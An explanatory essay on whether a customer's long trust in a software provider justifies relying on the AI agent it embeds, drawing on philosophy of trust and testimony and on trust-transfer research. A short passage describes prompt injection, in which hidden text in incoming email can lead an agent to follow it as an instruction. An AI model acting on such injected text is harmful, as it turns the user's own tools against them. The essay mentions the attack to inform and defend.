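# When trust in a platform provider should and should not extend to its AI agents

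## What is being trusted when a provider adds an AI agent to its platform?

An embedded agent is an AI system that a software company adds to a product its customers already use, and that takes actions there as well as giving answers. It can send an email, move a meeting or change an entry in a client database. The provider is the company that runs the product, and the customer is the person or organisation that uses it and has to decide whether to rely on the agent. Most customers have dealt with the provider for years, and people tend to extend their trust in a company to whatever it adds. Inherited trust is trust placed in an agent because of its provider, without separate evidence about the agent.

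Providers now often add AI agents to their platforms. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and 13 of them belonged to platforms that businesses use to automate their own work. Providers also release many new features at once. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 new features at one Microsoft conference in November 2026, 76 of them available immediately. A small firm won't assess 76 features one by one, so it has to rely on its general opinion of the provider.

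Suppose an accountancy firm of forty people has kept its email, calendars and client files with one office-software provider for ten years. The provider has never leaked a file, and when the service has gone down, the provider has admitted it and restored the service, usually by lunchtime. The provider then switches on an AI agent that can read the firm's email and files, send messages in an employee's name and change client records. One of the partners asks the agent to chase every client who hasn't sent in their year-end papers and update the records to match. The partner has no particular view about AI, but is willing to use the agent because they trust the provider.

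The example is invented, but it closely resembles a real product. Microsoft's user guide *Get started with Cowork* (2026) describes an agent inside Microsoft 365 that drafts and sends email, manages calendars and files, and runs recurring tasks on a schedule.

### Trust, reliance and warrant

Philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, though the accountants probably mean the same thing by "we trust our provider" and "we rely on our provider". To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work, without assuming anything about its motives or commitments, as the firm relies on its boiler. Trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", in the philosopher Katherine Hawley's phrase, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* adopts. Much of the philosophical debate is about what that factor is. In 1986 Annette Baier pointed to one mark of it, which is that people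 can betray trust, whereas a thing one merely relies on can only disappoint. It is worse when a friend breaks a promise to call than when an alarm clock fails to ring.

According to Baier, we trust people when we count on their good will, meaning that they care about us or about what we have entrusted to them. Critics replied that we trust strangers without assuming they care. On Hawley's account, which leaves out motive, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and that they will do it, for whatever reason. This account probably suits companies best, because a customer can read a provider's contracts and public promises, while the provider's good will is hard to establish and may not survive a change of management. A weakness of the account is that knowing about a commitment does little to help anyone predict what the other party will do when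 the commitment is only implicit.

People disagree about whether anyone can trust the agent itself in this sense. Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher who sat on the European Commission's expert group on AI, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025, *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*). On this view, a machine has no good will and nothing to betray. Ordinary speakers seem to disagree. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which participants found "I trust the AI" natural to say, but not "I trust the moon".

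The firm does not need to settle that dispute. People who say they trust an agent usually mean that they are willing to depend on it. A provider can make commitments and break them, whereas an agent either does the job or fails at it, so the plainest description is that the firm trusts its provider and relies on its agent. The firm then has to decide whether its trust in the provider gives it any good reason to rely on the agent.

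Warranted trust is trust supported by good reasons to think the trusted party will do what the truster expects. People can trust without such reasons, and their trust may still turn out well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes "justified" trust, which rests on good evidence, from "well-grounded" trust, which is placed in a party that really is trustworthy. Baltes and colleagues show how trust can be one without being the other. A customer who reads convincing but forged performance reports has evidence for trusting a bad system, while a customer who guesses may end up trusting a good one with no evidence. The accountants can do nothing about luck or such convincing forgeries, but they can ask what their evidence supports.

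Using a system doesn't prove that people trust it, let alone that their trust is warranted. Baltes and colleagues object to research that measures programmers' trust in AI tools by how much generated code they accept. Some of that research is by employees of companies with a commercial interest in adoption. Many programmers doubt the tools' accuracy and use them anyway. Likewise, if all forty accountants are using the agent by Friday, the firm has learned only that they find it convenient.

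Good reasons for trust depend on what is being trusted. For people and organisations, the usual reasons are ability, benevolence (good will) and integrity (honesty), a list from a 1995 model by the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman. For tools, Lankton and McKnight (2008), in *Do People Trust Facebook as a Technology or as a "Person"?*, list different qualities: functionality (it has the features the task needs), reliability (it works the same way each time) and helpfulness. McKnight, Carter and colleagues (2011), in *Trust in a specific technology*, observed that most information systems research had measured trust in people or firms, such as web vendors. They developed separate measures for trust in the technology itself.

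Before the agent, the accountants had no need to separate trust in the company from trust in its product. They saw whether email arrived thousands of times a month, so their good opinion of the company developed alongside their experience of its product. They have no such experience with the agent, only their good opinion of the company. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) similarly treats the assistant and its developer as separate objects of trust, and it distinguishes trust in competence from trust in "alignment", roughly having the right motives. A well-meaning company can still release an agent that confuses two clients with the same surname.

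### Who stands behind the agent

The accountants see one logo, but several parties contribute to the agent. The provider often did not make the part that the accountants would most like to know about.

That part is the AI model, which turns the partner's sentence into a series of actions. The company that trained it is the model developer. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues documented relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Except for those three companies and some Chinese developers, providers were building on another company's model. The provider adds the connections to email and files, the standing instructions, the approval prompts and the default settings.

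Microsoft's arrangements show how little of this a customer may notice. Until January 2026, an administrator who wanted Anthropic's models in Microsoft's office products had to opt in and accept Anthropic's own terms. That month, Microsoft made Anthropic a subprocessor, meaning a subcontractor that handles customers' data under Microsoft's terms, and switched the models on by default for most commercial customers, though not in the UK, the EU or its EFTA neighbours. In those countries, a separate setting covers Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. Microsoft turned it on by default for customers who joined after 25 March 2026 and told older customers to check their own default. Two Dublin firms with the same subscription can therefore have different companies' models working on their spreadsheets because one signed up in February and the other in April.

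The customer must also trust the provider's choice of supplier. Trusting a company to do a job (functional trust) is different from trusting it to judge who else can do it (referral trust).

Trusting an agent can also mean trusting the makers of its plugins, which are add-ons that give it new skills or link it to other services. Microsoft warns that third-party publishers supply the plugins for its agent and that the quality of the results depends on the publisher. Customers can also write their own skills, which Microsoft does not validate.

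The last party is the customer, specifically whoever administers its software. The administrator decides which employees get the agent and which plugins they may use. File permissions the administrator set years ago also affect what the agent can reach. The agent described in Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork common questions* inherits the permissions of the employee using it. Suppose the accountancy firm left a payroll folder open to all staff in 2019, and no harm came of it because nobody knew it was there. An agent that searches everything an employee may open can find that folder in seconds. The provider has done nothing wrong, and its ten good years don't show whether the firm set its permissions correctly.

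Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as a joint product of the platform and its customer, in which neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributes. The provider cannot anticipate every office where the agent will run, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Ken Thompson raised an older form of this worry in a 1984 lecture, pointing out that anyone who runs a program also depends on the tools that built it, which the user never sees. *Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (V, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) applies his point to chains of AI agents, where one agent starts from another's unexamined output.

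### How an agent differs from ordinary software

Like earlier software, including the accountants' email program, the agent has a long supply chain, but it behaves differently.

A Send button does one thing, which its designers settled before anyone pressed it. The partner's instruction to "chase every client who hasn't sent in their year-end papers" leaves nearly everything open, including whether to chase a client who has agreed an extension by phone or one whose papers came by post, and how stern the third reminder should be. Handling instructions like this is what makes a system an agent. To be included in the index that Staufer and colleagues compiled, a system had to handle under-specified requests and make at least three tool calls (uses of an outside program or service) without step-by-step direction. Interpreting loose instructions makes an agent useful but also risky, and Microsoft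 lists misreading of ambiguous or overly broad instructions among its agent's limitations.

The agent learns how to fill those gaps through training. When a rule in ordinary software is wrong, a programmer can find the line and change it. The agent's model has no line that deals with clients who have extensions, because its developer adjusted it over huge quantities of examples until its outputs were good enough. The agent may therefore handle one request well and a slightly reworded version badly. V and colleagues call consistent behaviour across similar requests "stability", and they suggest that research on trust in coding agents has examined it less than correctness or transparency.

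An agent also acts on material from outside the firm. It must read incoming mail to find out who has sent their papers, and anybody can send the firm mail. If a message contains text written to look like an instruction, the agent may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and Microsoft tells users to watch for it. It might take only a sentence of ordinary English, perhaps in white type on a white background, whereas older attacks through malicious attachments needed working code and usually somebody to click on them.

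Online software has always changed under its users, but they can usually see the changes, such as a moved menu or a new button. When a provider updates an agent's model, the screen can stay exactly the same while the agent answers the same request differently. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) lists what developers of AI assistants keep the discretion to revise, including the system's behaviour, its memory and the thresholds at which it intervenes. Providers announce some of these changes, and Microsoft's customers can subscribe to notices of changes to its list of AI subprocessors. But the accountants will not learn from a notice about a new supplier that their reminders have become ruder, or that the agent now treats a scanned signature as a completed form.

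### What "I trust the provider" can mean

Everett and colleagues argue that "Do people trust AI?" is too coarse a question and should give way to "Trust which AI to do what?" The partner's remark about the provider needs the same treatment. It could express any of four beliefs:

1. The provider will guard our data.
2. The provider will tell us the truth.
3. The provider will fix faults.
4. The provider's agent will act correctly.

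Ten years of safe storage are good evidence that a provider will keep data safe, at least while its practices stay the same, and this is the belief that providers encourage customers to extend to their agents. Microsoft advertises that its agent "inherits" the security, privacy and compliance protections of the wider product. Those protections are valuable, but an agent that has them could still send a stern reminder to a client who already paid and filed in March.

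Trusting a provider's honesty can give a user, such as an accountant, a reason to rely less on its agent. Microsoft, for example, states that its agent is not meant for work that needs guaranteed accuracy without human review, such as legal filings.

A provider's record of fixing faults matters most when the customer can wait for the repair, as when an outage delays email. If an AI agent sends a message to the wrong client, the message can't be unsent, and if the cause lies in the model's training, the provider may have to ask another company to fix it.

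Only the belief that the agent will act correctly is about the agent's performance, and the ten years provide almost no evidence for it because there was no agent during that time. It is also more than one belief, because it depends on what the agent is doing and who is checking. In an example from V and colleagues, an AI writes a software fix. If a programmer reads the fix before accepting it, it still has to be right, but someone will probably catch an error. If the agent installs the same fix unread, a careful person should ask for different evidence, mainly about how bad a failure would be and how soon anyone would notice.

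Office agents move easily between working with and without the user's review. Microsoft's agent shows a preview of an email and waits for approval before sending it, but the same menu has a "Don't ask again" option that skips the prompt for similar actions in the rest of the conversation. For scheduled tasks, Microsoft explains that the user may give approval once, during set-up, and the task can then run unattended. Some philosophers hold that a person who monitors another closely enough has stopped trusting them, but *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats the question as still open. Whatever the answer is for people, an accountant who has been reading every draft hardly depends on the agent to get them right until she stops reading them.

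So when the partner says "we trust them", the firm still has to work out which of the four beliefs the partner holds, and which of those support relying on the agent for each task: finding a file, drafting a reminder, sending it, or changing the client's record unsupervised.

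## Do people carry their trust in a provider over to its AI?

The accountancy partner who uses the agent because they trust the provider is behaving much as researchers would expect. People often judge something new by their opinion of something familiar that seems connected with it. Researchers call this trust transfer and have studied it since at least the 1970s. Much of the later work is about websites and online shopping.

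### How trust crosses a link

Katherine Stewart set out the theory in *Trust Transfer on the World Wide Web* (2003). Trust transfer requires a source the person already trusts, a target they don't know, and a perceived link between the two. A customer who thinks two companies do business together may carry trust from one to the other even if the companies have no dealings with each other.

Stewart tested this with hypertext links. When one organisation's website linked to another's, people were more likely to think the two did business together and were similar, and those who thought so trusted the linked site more. A picture of a building on a shop's website also made people more likely to say they would buy from the shop, which Stewart attributed to the trust people already have in physical shops.

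The proposed mechanism is sorting by category. Stewart and Zhang (2002), in *An Experimental Examination of the Effects of the Nature and Direction of Hypertext Links*, took it from research on how observers see groups of people. A family, for example, looks more like a group than a queue at a bank does. When a collection looks like a group, observers quickly form an impression of the whole and fit later information to it. So once customers judge one member trustworthy, they tend to assume the others are too, without assessing them.

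In a pretest with 114 people shopping for a laptop, Stewart and Zhang compared different links from a well-known computing magazine to an unknown seller. People who saw a link thought the two organisations had many more dealings with each other than people who saw none. Whether the link was labelled "partner" or "advertiser" mattered far less. The more dealings people perceived, the more they trusted the seller. Perceived similarity made no difference to trust, although it had in Stewart's other experiment, so it is unclear how much similarity contributes to trust.

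An embedded agent is much more closely linked to its provider than a laptop seller is to a magazine, because it sits inside the provider's product and shares its login and bill. If the theory is right, customers should very easily put the agent and the provider in one category, though neither experiment tested a case like this.

### Trust in the system and trust in its maker

People can also keep the two apart, at least once they have used the product. Matthias Söllner examined this in *Same Same But Different?* (2020), using data from a European university whose IT centre provided a new, optional information system for students. The system brought together information that had been scattered over several websites. Over about two months, 234 students completed three questionnaires. The first covered their experience of the system and the IT centre, the second their trust in each, and the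 third how much they used the system and how loyal they felt to the centre, meaning how willing they were to recommend it or use its other systems.

Students who trusted the system more used it more. With trust in the IT centre held constant, a student whose trust in the system was one standard deviation above average used it about a third of a standard deviation more than average (path coefficient .36). Trust in the centre had practically no connection with use (.01), but it was strongly connected with loyalty (.67), which trust in the system hardly affected (.05). Söllner had expected each kind of trust to have at least a weak effect on both outcomes.

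The sources of trust differed too. Students who thought the IT centre communicated well trusted the centre more, but they didn't trust the system noticeably more. Being able to customise the system raised trust only in the system. A provider that sends prompt, honest notices about outages can evidently earn trust for itself without earning any for its software.

This doesn't contradict trust transfer. The students had had the system for two months when Söllner asked about trust, so it was no longer unfamiliar to them, and he did not test whether their trust in the IT centre had made them trust the system more at first. The loyalty result suggests that people who trust a provider are willing to try the next thing it offers, which is when inherited trust could have an effect. The accountants are at that point with their agent.

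### Trust in a car nobody has driven

The study closest to their situation is about self-driving cars. In *Achieving Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Renner, Lins and colleagues (2021) asked whether people who trust a car maker and an AI company also trust the provider of a car that combines their work. They recruited 432 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, and analysed 379 responses after removing 31 people who failed attention checks and 22 who rushed.

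Each participant thought of a trustworthy AI company they knew and liked, such as Microsoft or Google, and rated their trust in it, then did the same for a car maker. After reading an unrelated text, they imagined their employer offering them a company car, either a conventional one or one that could drive itself on the highway. The researchers told them that the AI company and the car maker were cooperating on the self-driving car, and asked how much they trusted the car and its provider.

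Trust in the car maker and trust in the AI company had path coefficients of .270 and .345 to trust in the provider of the self-driving car. The difference may be due to chance, since the confidence intervals (.141 to .394 and .199 to .480) overlap so much. Renner and colleagues regard the two sources as equally strong and call both effects small. The results for trust in the technology were similar, with coefficients of .292 from conventional cars and .264 from existing AI products.

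Participants' trust in the self-driving car and in its provider were so closely related that the researchers could not treat them as distinct in one model and had to analyse them separately. Söllner's students had easily distinguished the system from its provider. An obvious explanation is that the students had used their system, whereas nobody had driven the car, which didn't exist. People may start to judge a product separately from its maker only once they have some experience of it. This is a guess, because the two studies used different questionnaires and different people, but some laboratory evidence described below also suggests it.

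A survey that people complete in one sitting can't show that trust in one company causes trust in another. Someone who is generally optimistic about technology will rate the AI company, the car maker and the new car highly. Renner and colleagues adjusted for people's general tendency to trust, which did predict all of these ratings, but no such adjustment is complete. Every participant also heard about the partnership, so there was no comparison group to show what the link itself contributed. Stewart's evidence is better on that point because the experimenter varied the link.

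The survey also provides little evidence about behaviour. Trust in the new provider predicted people's intention to choose the self-driving car (.674), but both were measured by questionnaire answers. Because participants started by naming companies they already liked, the results don't show whether distrust carries over too.

Renner, Lins and other colleagues later interviewed 25 people in Germany, for about fifteen minutes each, to find out when one source of trust matters more than another. In *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Convergence and its Moderating Effect on Multi-Source Trust Transfer*, they suggest this depends partly on which technology seems to be in control and which company seems to contribute most to the product. If that holds for office software, the accountants' opinion of their provider should matter most while the agent only suggests replies. Once the agent sends replies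 unprompted, their opinion of the model developer should matter more, if they know who it is.

### What happens when one part fails

Trust research in aviation and industry has mostly focused on a different question, which is whether people still trust the rest of a system when one automated part goes wrong. People with component-specific trust judge each part on its own performance, while people with system-wide trust place the same level of trust in all the parts.

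Keller and Rice (2009), in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants do a tracking task that simulated flying a drone and, at the same time, watch two gauges, each with an automated aid to detect faults. The aids differed in reliability, but participants seemed to combine their experience of both into one overall impression instead of judging each one separately.

With only two gauges, a bad aid makes up half the system, so participants were perhaps not far wrong to trust the whole system less. Later experiments made the bad aid a smaller share of the system, but the effect persisted. Rice and Geels used four gauges in 2010, and Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight in 2013, with one aid that was right only 70% of the time in the faulty conditions. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues,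 2016) reports that false alarms in the eight-gauge experiment damaged trust in the other aids more than missed faults did. In the four-gauge experiment, giving participants accurate details of each aid's reliability didn't eliminate the effect.

Passengers react similarly, at least in hypothetical scenarios. In *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust in Aircraft Automation* (2014), Winter, Rice and Reid asked 98 Europeans to imagine a four-hour flight. Some read a version in which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake. They trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and even the seat-back video screens less than participants who read about an uneventful flight did. In most cases, trust in the unrelated devices fell nearly as far as trust in the masks.

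Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment with 94 Americans, then ran a version about a rental car with another 120. Some of the second group read that the car's low-fuel light came on when the tank was almost full. In both studies, people who read about a fault had less trust in unrelated devices, such as the car's brakes and power steering. Whether a failure had occurred accounted for 37% of the variation in people's average ratings for the plane and 33% for the car, though those averages include the device that failed. Age, income, education and familiarity with automation didn't predict who would lose trust in the working devices. The only predictor was how strongly people disliked automation failures.

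Winter and colleagues call this reaction illogical to some extent, which is slightly unfair to the passengers. The same airline maintains the masks and the flaps, so a fault in one is at least weak evidence about the other. The laboratory participants had less reason to react this way, particularly those who had been told how reliable each aid was.

People don't always trust or distrust a system as a whole. In the early 1990s, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which one of three automated subsystems sometimes failed, and their trust in the other two held up. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) points out that these experiments ran over several days, whereas most of the others gave people less than an hour with the system. Again, experience seems to help people tell the parts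 apart.

Lopez and colleagues tried a quicker method. They had 82 students use a simulated smart home to set the lights in four rooms, either by hand or through a voice assistant. For half of the students one voice handled the whole house, and for the rest each room had an assistant with its own name and voice. In the first 12 rounds everything worked. In the next 48, the living-room assistant failed 40% of the time while the other rooms stayed perfect. The students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each stage, with these average results:

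| Room | One voice: before | One voice: after | Four voices: before | Four voices: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living room (failing) | 47 | 21 | 45 | 24 |
| Bedroom | 45 | 68 | 46 | 42 |
| Kitchen | 46 | 65 | 45 | 43 |
| Dining room | 46 | 63 | 44 | 41 |

With four voices, students lost trust in the living room, and their trust in the other rooms did not change significantly. With one voice, the failure affected their opinion of every room, and they unexpectedly trusted the working rooms more than before. Lopez and colleagues interpret this as system-wide trust, because opinions of the working rooms shifted when only the faulty one had changed. They also acknowledge that the students may just have been learning how reliable the working rooms were. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, though the second leaves it unclear why students with four voices didn't learn the same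 thing.

The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the assistants. Both groups used the living-room automation less after it began to fail. So people may say that a fault has changed their view of the whole system but keep using the parts that work. In other studies, system-wide trust usually does affect performance, because people waste time double-checking aids that work.

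If people form one overall impression, a bad component should gain as much from the good ones around it as they lose from it, but there is little sign of this in the smart home. The one-voice living room shared its name with three perfect rooms, and its rating still fell to 21, about as low as when it had its own voice. A good opinion did spread in the website experiments, but only to a target people didn't already know. A respected name probably gives a new component a better start, but helps it much less once people have watched it fail. None of these experiments gave people a new component after they had worked with a reliable one for years, as the provider did with the accountants.

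### Which providers people would let run an agent

For *In companies we trust*, Frank, Jacobsen and colleagues (2023) asked 503 Danish adults in March 2021 about AI services from companies they already used. The survey covered 23 companies, including grocers, mobile operators and streaming services. For each company, people said how likely they were to start using an AI service that made recommendations, and one that made decisions for them, such as renewing a subscription or ordering goods it expected them to want.

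The more people trusted a company, the more willing they were to use its AI. This held across all 23 companies, but the connection was weaker when the AI made decisions than when it made recommendations. Each standard deviation of extra trust went with roughly half a point more willingness, on a seven-point scale, to use the recommending service, and a quarter of a point more for the deciding one. People were also less willing to use the deciding service on average (2.7 against 3.8). In a smaller follow-up, 81 Danes said that an AI that makes decisions didn't fit well with their image of the company they trusted most, as one would expect if people sort by category.

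This is the most relevant survey for embedded agents, because it separates advice from action. It suggests customers sense that a good grocer isn't necessarily good at making decisions. But Frank and colleagues recorded intentions towards imaginary services, and trust in the company explained only about 4% of the variation in those intentions. Their survey also predates ChatGPT by more than a year, and people have since become much more used to AI.

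More recent figures come from PYMNTS, a trade publication for payments and commerce companies, which runs surveys through its own research arm. Its articles name no outside sponsor for either of the two surveys described here. *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy*, from early 2026, reports whose agent American shoppers would trust most to buy things for them. Among those open to using generative AI, just over a quarter chose their digital wallet provider, nearly a fifth chose a card issuer, and 16% chose the merchants they shop with. No type of provider came close to a majority. Of people who already used AI in a merchant's app or website, 58% preferred to complete the purchase themselves.

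PYMNTS attributes the ranking to banks' and wallets' long experience with refunds and reversals, which leads people to expect that they can undo a mistake. This is plausible, though it also flatters many PYMNTS readers. If it's true, these shoppers are relying on the provider to fix mistakes, not on its agent to buy the right sofa. That is reasonable for a purchase that can be returned, but less so for an email, which usually can't be taken back once sent.

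A vignette experiment on AI companies gives another reason to think that people judge an agent by facts about something other than the agent. *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies* (Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho, 2025) varied descriptions of a company's transparency, benevolence, standards, data quality and reliability. Transparency and benevolence raised trust most, and following outside standards also helped. Technical performance mattered less because participants assumed that the technology worked well enough for their limited use of it, although whether an agent works well enough is what its customer most needs to find out.

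However, being part of a familiar app doesn't guarantee that an AI tool will be well received. *Embedded AI Is Losing the Trust Race to Dedicated Platforms* reports the results of a March 2026 PYMNTS survey of 2,111 American adults. For six of eight kinds of task, fewer people than in earlier surveys named AI built into merchants' apps and other websites as the most helpful tool. The largest fall was 12.1 percentage points, for learning and self-improvement. Dedicated AI platforms gained in several areas, including 6.2 points in health and wellness. Despite the headline, the survey question measured helpfulness rather than trust, and people can trust a tool they find unhelpful.

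### When the AI costs the provider trust

Trust in the provider can also fall. Stewart and Zhang suggested that a link might lower people's trust in the better-known organisation if they met the unknown one first and judged the pair by it. The gauge experiments suggest a similar risk for providers. If customers see the agent and the email program as one system, a few badly addressed reminders could make them doubt the email program, even if it works as well as before.

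An AI feature may lower trust in a brand even when nothing goes wrong. In *Sharing information with AI (versus a human) impairs brand trust*, Lefkeli, Karataş and Gürhan-Canli (2024) ran two pilot studies and nine experiments with 2,887 participants in all. People trusted a brand less after giving personal information to its AI than after giving it to a human employee. They assumed that the AI would share the information with a larger audience, which made them feel exploited. The effect was stronger among people who worried about privacy, and weaker when the company assured them of confidentiality, when the AI seemed more human or when the information was less relevant.

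This is better evidence of cause than a survey, because the experimenters decided who dealt with an AI and who dealt with a person. It applies less directly to the accountants, because their email program had no human behind it for the agent to replace. The effect also depends on what people think will happen to their data, not on how well they expect the AI to do its job. Lefkeli and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, which found that people blamed a brand less for a harmful error when an algorithm had made it than when a person had.

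These studies show how people extend trust, but not whether they are right to. In most of them, trust couldn't be compared with actual performance, because the self-driving car and the Danish shopping services were imaginary. The smart home is an exception, because its bedroom lights were real and worked every time for both groups of students. Students in a house with one voice ended up rating their trust in the lights at 68 out of 100, while those in a house with four voices rated it at 42, so at least one group's trust didn't match the lights' reliability. The accountants may be just as sincere in trusting their agent, but the partner's confidence in it is not evidence that it will write to the right clients.

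## When is it reasonable to take a provider's word about its agent?

Besides their own opinion of the provider, the accountants have its statements about the agent. Its product page describes the agent as "safe and reliable", and the account manager repeated this on the phone. Philosophers call such statements testimony, and study them as a source of belief or knowledge for the hearer. The firm learned most of what it knows about its clients' finances from testimony, so it can hardly refuse testimony on principle.

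### Does the firm need reasons of its own?

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to believe a speaker. They are called this because they think testimony gets all its authority from observation and inference. David Hume gave the classic statement of the view in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that we believe witnesses because we have found that reports usually match the facts. He also listed grounds for doubt, such as when witnesses contradict one another, insist too forcefully or "have an interest in what they affirm".

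By Hume's standard, the firm has good grounds for believing some of what its provider tells it, such as that email will be back by lunchtime, because those announcements have usually been right. It has never been able to check the provider's statements about agents against what agents do.

The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has done nearly as much checking as Hume's account requires. People who try to check soon end up relying on testimony again. For example, an accountant who wants to confirm that the email outage is over will probably ask a colleague whether theirs is working. Coady concluded that testimony is as basic a source of knowledge as perception or memory, and that we can't justify trusting it without already relying on it.

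In *Against Gullibility* (1994), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker gave up on justifying testimony in general and defended a narrower rule. She argued that an adult should assess whether a particular speaker is trustworthy on a particular topic, meaning both sincere and competent. The assessment can be quick and relies largely on ordinary knowledge of people. You can assume that a stranger knows what they had for breakfast, but not that a software company knows how its agent will behave in your office.

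Non-reductionists hold that people may accept what they are told by default and need reasons only to reject it. Thomas Reid, Hume's Scottish contemporary, argued in *An Inquiry into the Human Mind* (1764) that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what others tell them. If belief in testimony came from experience, he pointed out, it would be weakest in children, who in fact believe nearly everything until they encounter lies. The American philosopher Tyler Burge gave a modern version of this view in *Content Preservation* (1993), arguing that people may accept a claim that they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. He reasons, roughly, that an intelligible message normally comes from a rational source and that rational sources normally aim at the truth.

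The two camps often reach the same conclusion. Suppose a new firm that has never dealt with the provider reads in the user guide that the agent shows a preview of every email before sending it. Burge would let the firm simply believe this. Fricker would want some reason to think the guide's writers knew this and were being honest. The firm can easily find one, since the writers could look at the product while they wrote and any user could catch a mistake within a minute.

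They also nearly agree that we should not take a provider's word that its agent is "safe and reliable". Burge's default lasts only until the hearer has a reason for doubt, and an adult reading a sales page already has one. Reid similarly wrote that experience teaches us to limit our credulity.

Their disagreement matters for claims with no obvious evidence on either side. Suppose a support engineer with nothing to sell tells the accountants that the agent handles clients who share a surname well. Reid and Burge would let them believe it until something suggests otherwise. Fricker would have them ask whether the engineer is in a position to know, and suspend judgement if they can't tell. Fricker's rule seems better here, because the first sign of trouble may be that one Mr Hughes has received another's tax papers. A non-reductionist could give the same advice, since a right to believe something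 isn't always enough to act on when a mistake would be serious.

### Depending on experts one cannot check

Fricker's question is hard for accountants to answer, because they cannot judge an engineer's work on an AI agent. The philosopher John Hardwig thought this position was normal, even among experts. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) he described a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment, and some would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a particular number. Hardwig concluded that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if they have good reason to think somebody else has it, and that deferring can then be more rational than thinking for oneself.

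It isn't lazy for the firm to defer to the provider's engineers about how the agent works. The accountants should find this easy to accept, since their own clients defer to them in the same way and few ever rework a tax computation.

But Hardwig's argument requires somebody to have the evidence. Somebody measured the particles in the physics experiment, whereas quite possibly nobody has measured how often the agent writes to the wrong client when it works with the folders of a typical forty-person firm. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), Hardwig argued that deferring to an expert makes sense only if the expert is truthful, competent, conscientious and realistic about the limits of their own knowledge. A provider can easily meet the first three conditions and fail the last.

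If Jennifer Lackey, another American philosopher, is right, the firm can learn things from the provider that the provider itself doesn't know. In *Learning from Words* (2008) she imagines a schoolteacher, a devout creationist, who teaches evolution accurately because it is her job. Her pupils come to know that humans evolved from earlier species, although the teacher doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it. According to Lackey, what matters is whether the statement is reliable, whatever the speaker believes.

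This fits companies rather well. The firm can learn from an account manager who reads out the results of a sound test, even if the manager privately thinks AI agents are a fad. It could also learn from a web page that automatically publishes last night's test results, even if no employee had looked at the page. Those who think speakers can pass on only what they know might reply that the test's designers have the knowledge and the manager or web page only relays it. On either view, the accountants should find out how the provider arrived at its statement and not worry much about how convinced the person on the phone sounds.

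Lackey also requires the hearer to have some positive reason for accepting the statement, so she isn't a non-reductionist. On her view, the firm gains knowledge from a statement only if the statement is reliable and the firm has a positive reason to accept it.

### An honest provider can still be wrong

The firm's ten good years with its provider are mainly evidence that the provider is sincere. The provider may still not know how the agent will behave in this office.

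The provider knows where it stores the firm's files, whether the agent asks before sending and, if it keeps good records, how often users everywhere undo what the agent has done. It is far better informed on these matters than any customer, and its honesty is worth a lot here because an honest provider will tell customers what it knows.

However honest it is, a provider doesn't know that the firm has two clients called Hughes, that nobody has tidied its client list since 2021, or that the partner tends to write "chase the usual lot". The provider can report the agent's average result across many customers, but that average may be a poor guide for a firm that differs from the others in ways that confuse the agent.

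The provider may also depend on what someone else knows about the model. Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies* notes that its author could find no documentation for running Microsoft's Copilot Cowork agent on models other than Anthropic's. When Microsoft describes how that agent's model was trained to behave, it must be at least partly passing on what Anthropic has told it.

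Even the model developer's knowledge has limits. In his personal essay *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (October 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, concedes that nobody can attribute a model's output to particular training data or settings inside the model. An engineer can still know from testing that an agent usually does a job well, as doctors knew that aspirin worked long before they knew why. But this knowledge covers little beyond the situations tested.

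A customer should ask the provider how it knows that what it says about its agent is true. Suppose one provider answers that it ran the agent on 4,000 reminder emails in the files of small accountancy firms, and that 11 went to the wrong person. Another answers that it takes safety extremely seriously. The second provider may well be sincere, but the customer was asking about its competence.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

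In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the American philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree with each, what qualified people think of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their past records.

Most customers hear only from the provider, so a customer first has to find an expert who disagrees with it. That expert might be a security researcher, a rival provider or another firm's IT manager who tried the agent and switched it off.

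Once there are two sides, the accountants can listen to both, but they won't follow much of the technical detail. Goldman suggests that a novice can still notice indirect signs, such as which expert answers the other's objections and which keeps changing the subject. If a researcher reports that a hidden instruction in an email can take over the agent, and the provider replies by listing its data centres, an accountant who doesn't know how the attack works can still tell that the provider hasn't answered. The method's weakness is that companies employ people who are very good at sounding responsive.

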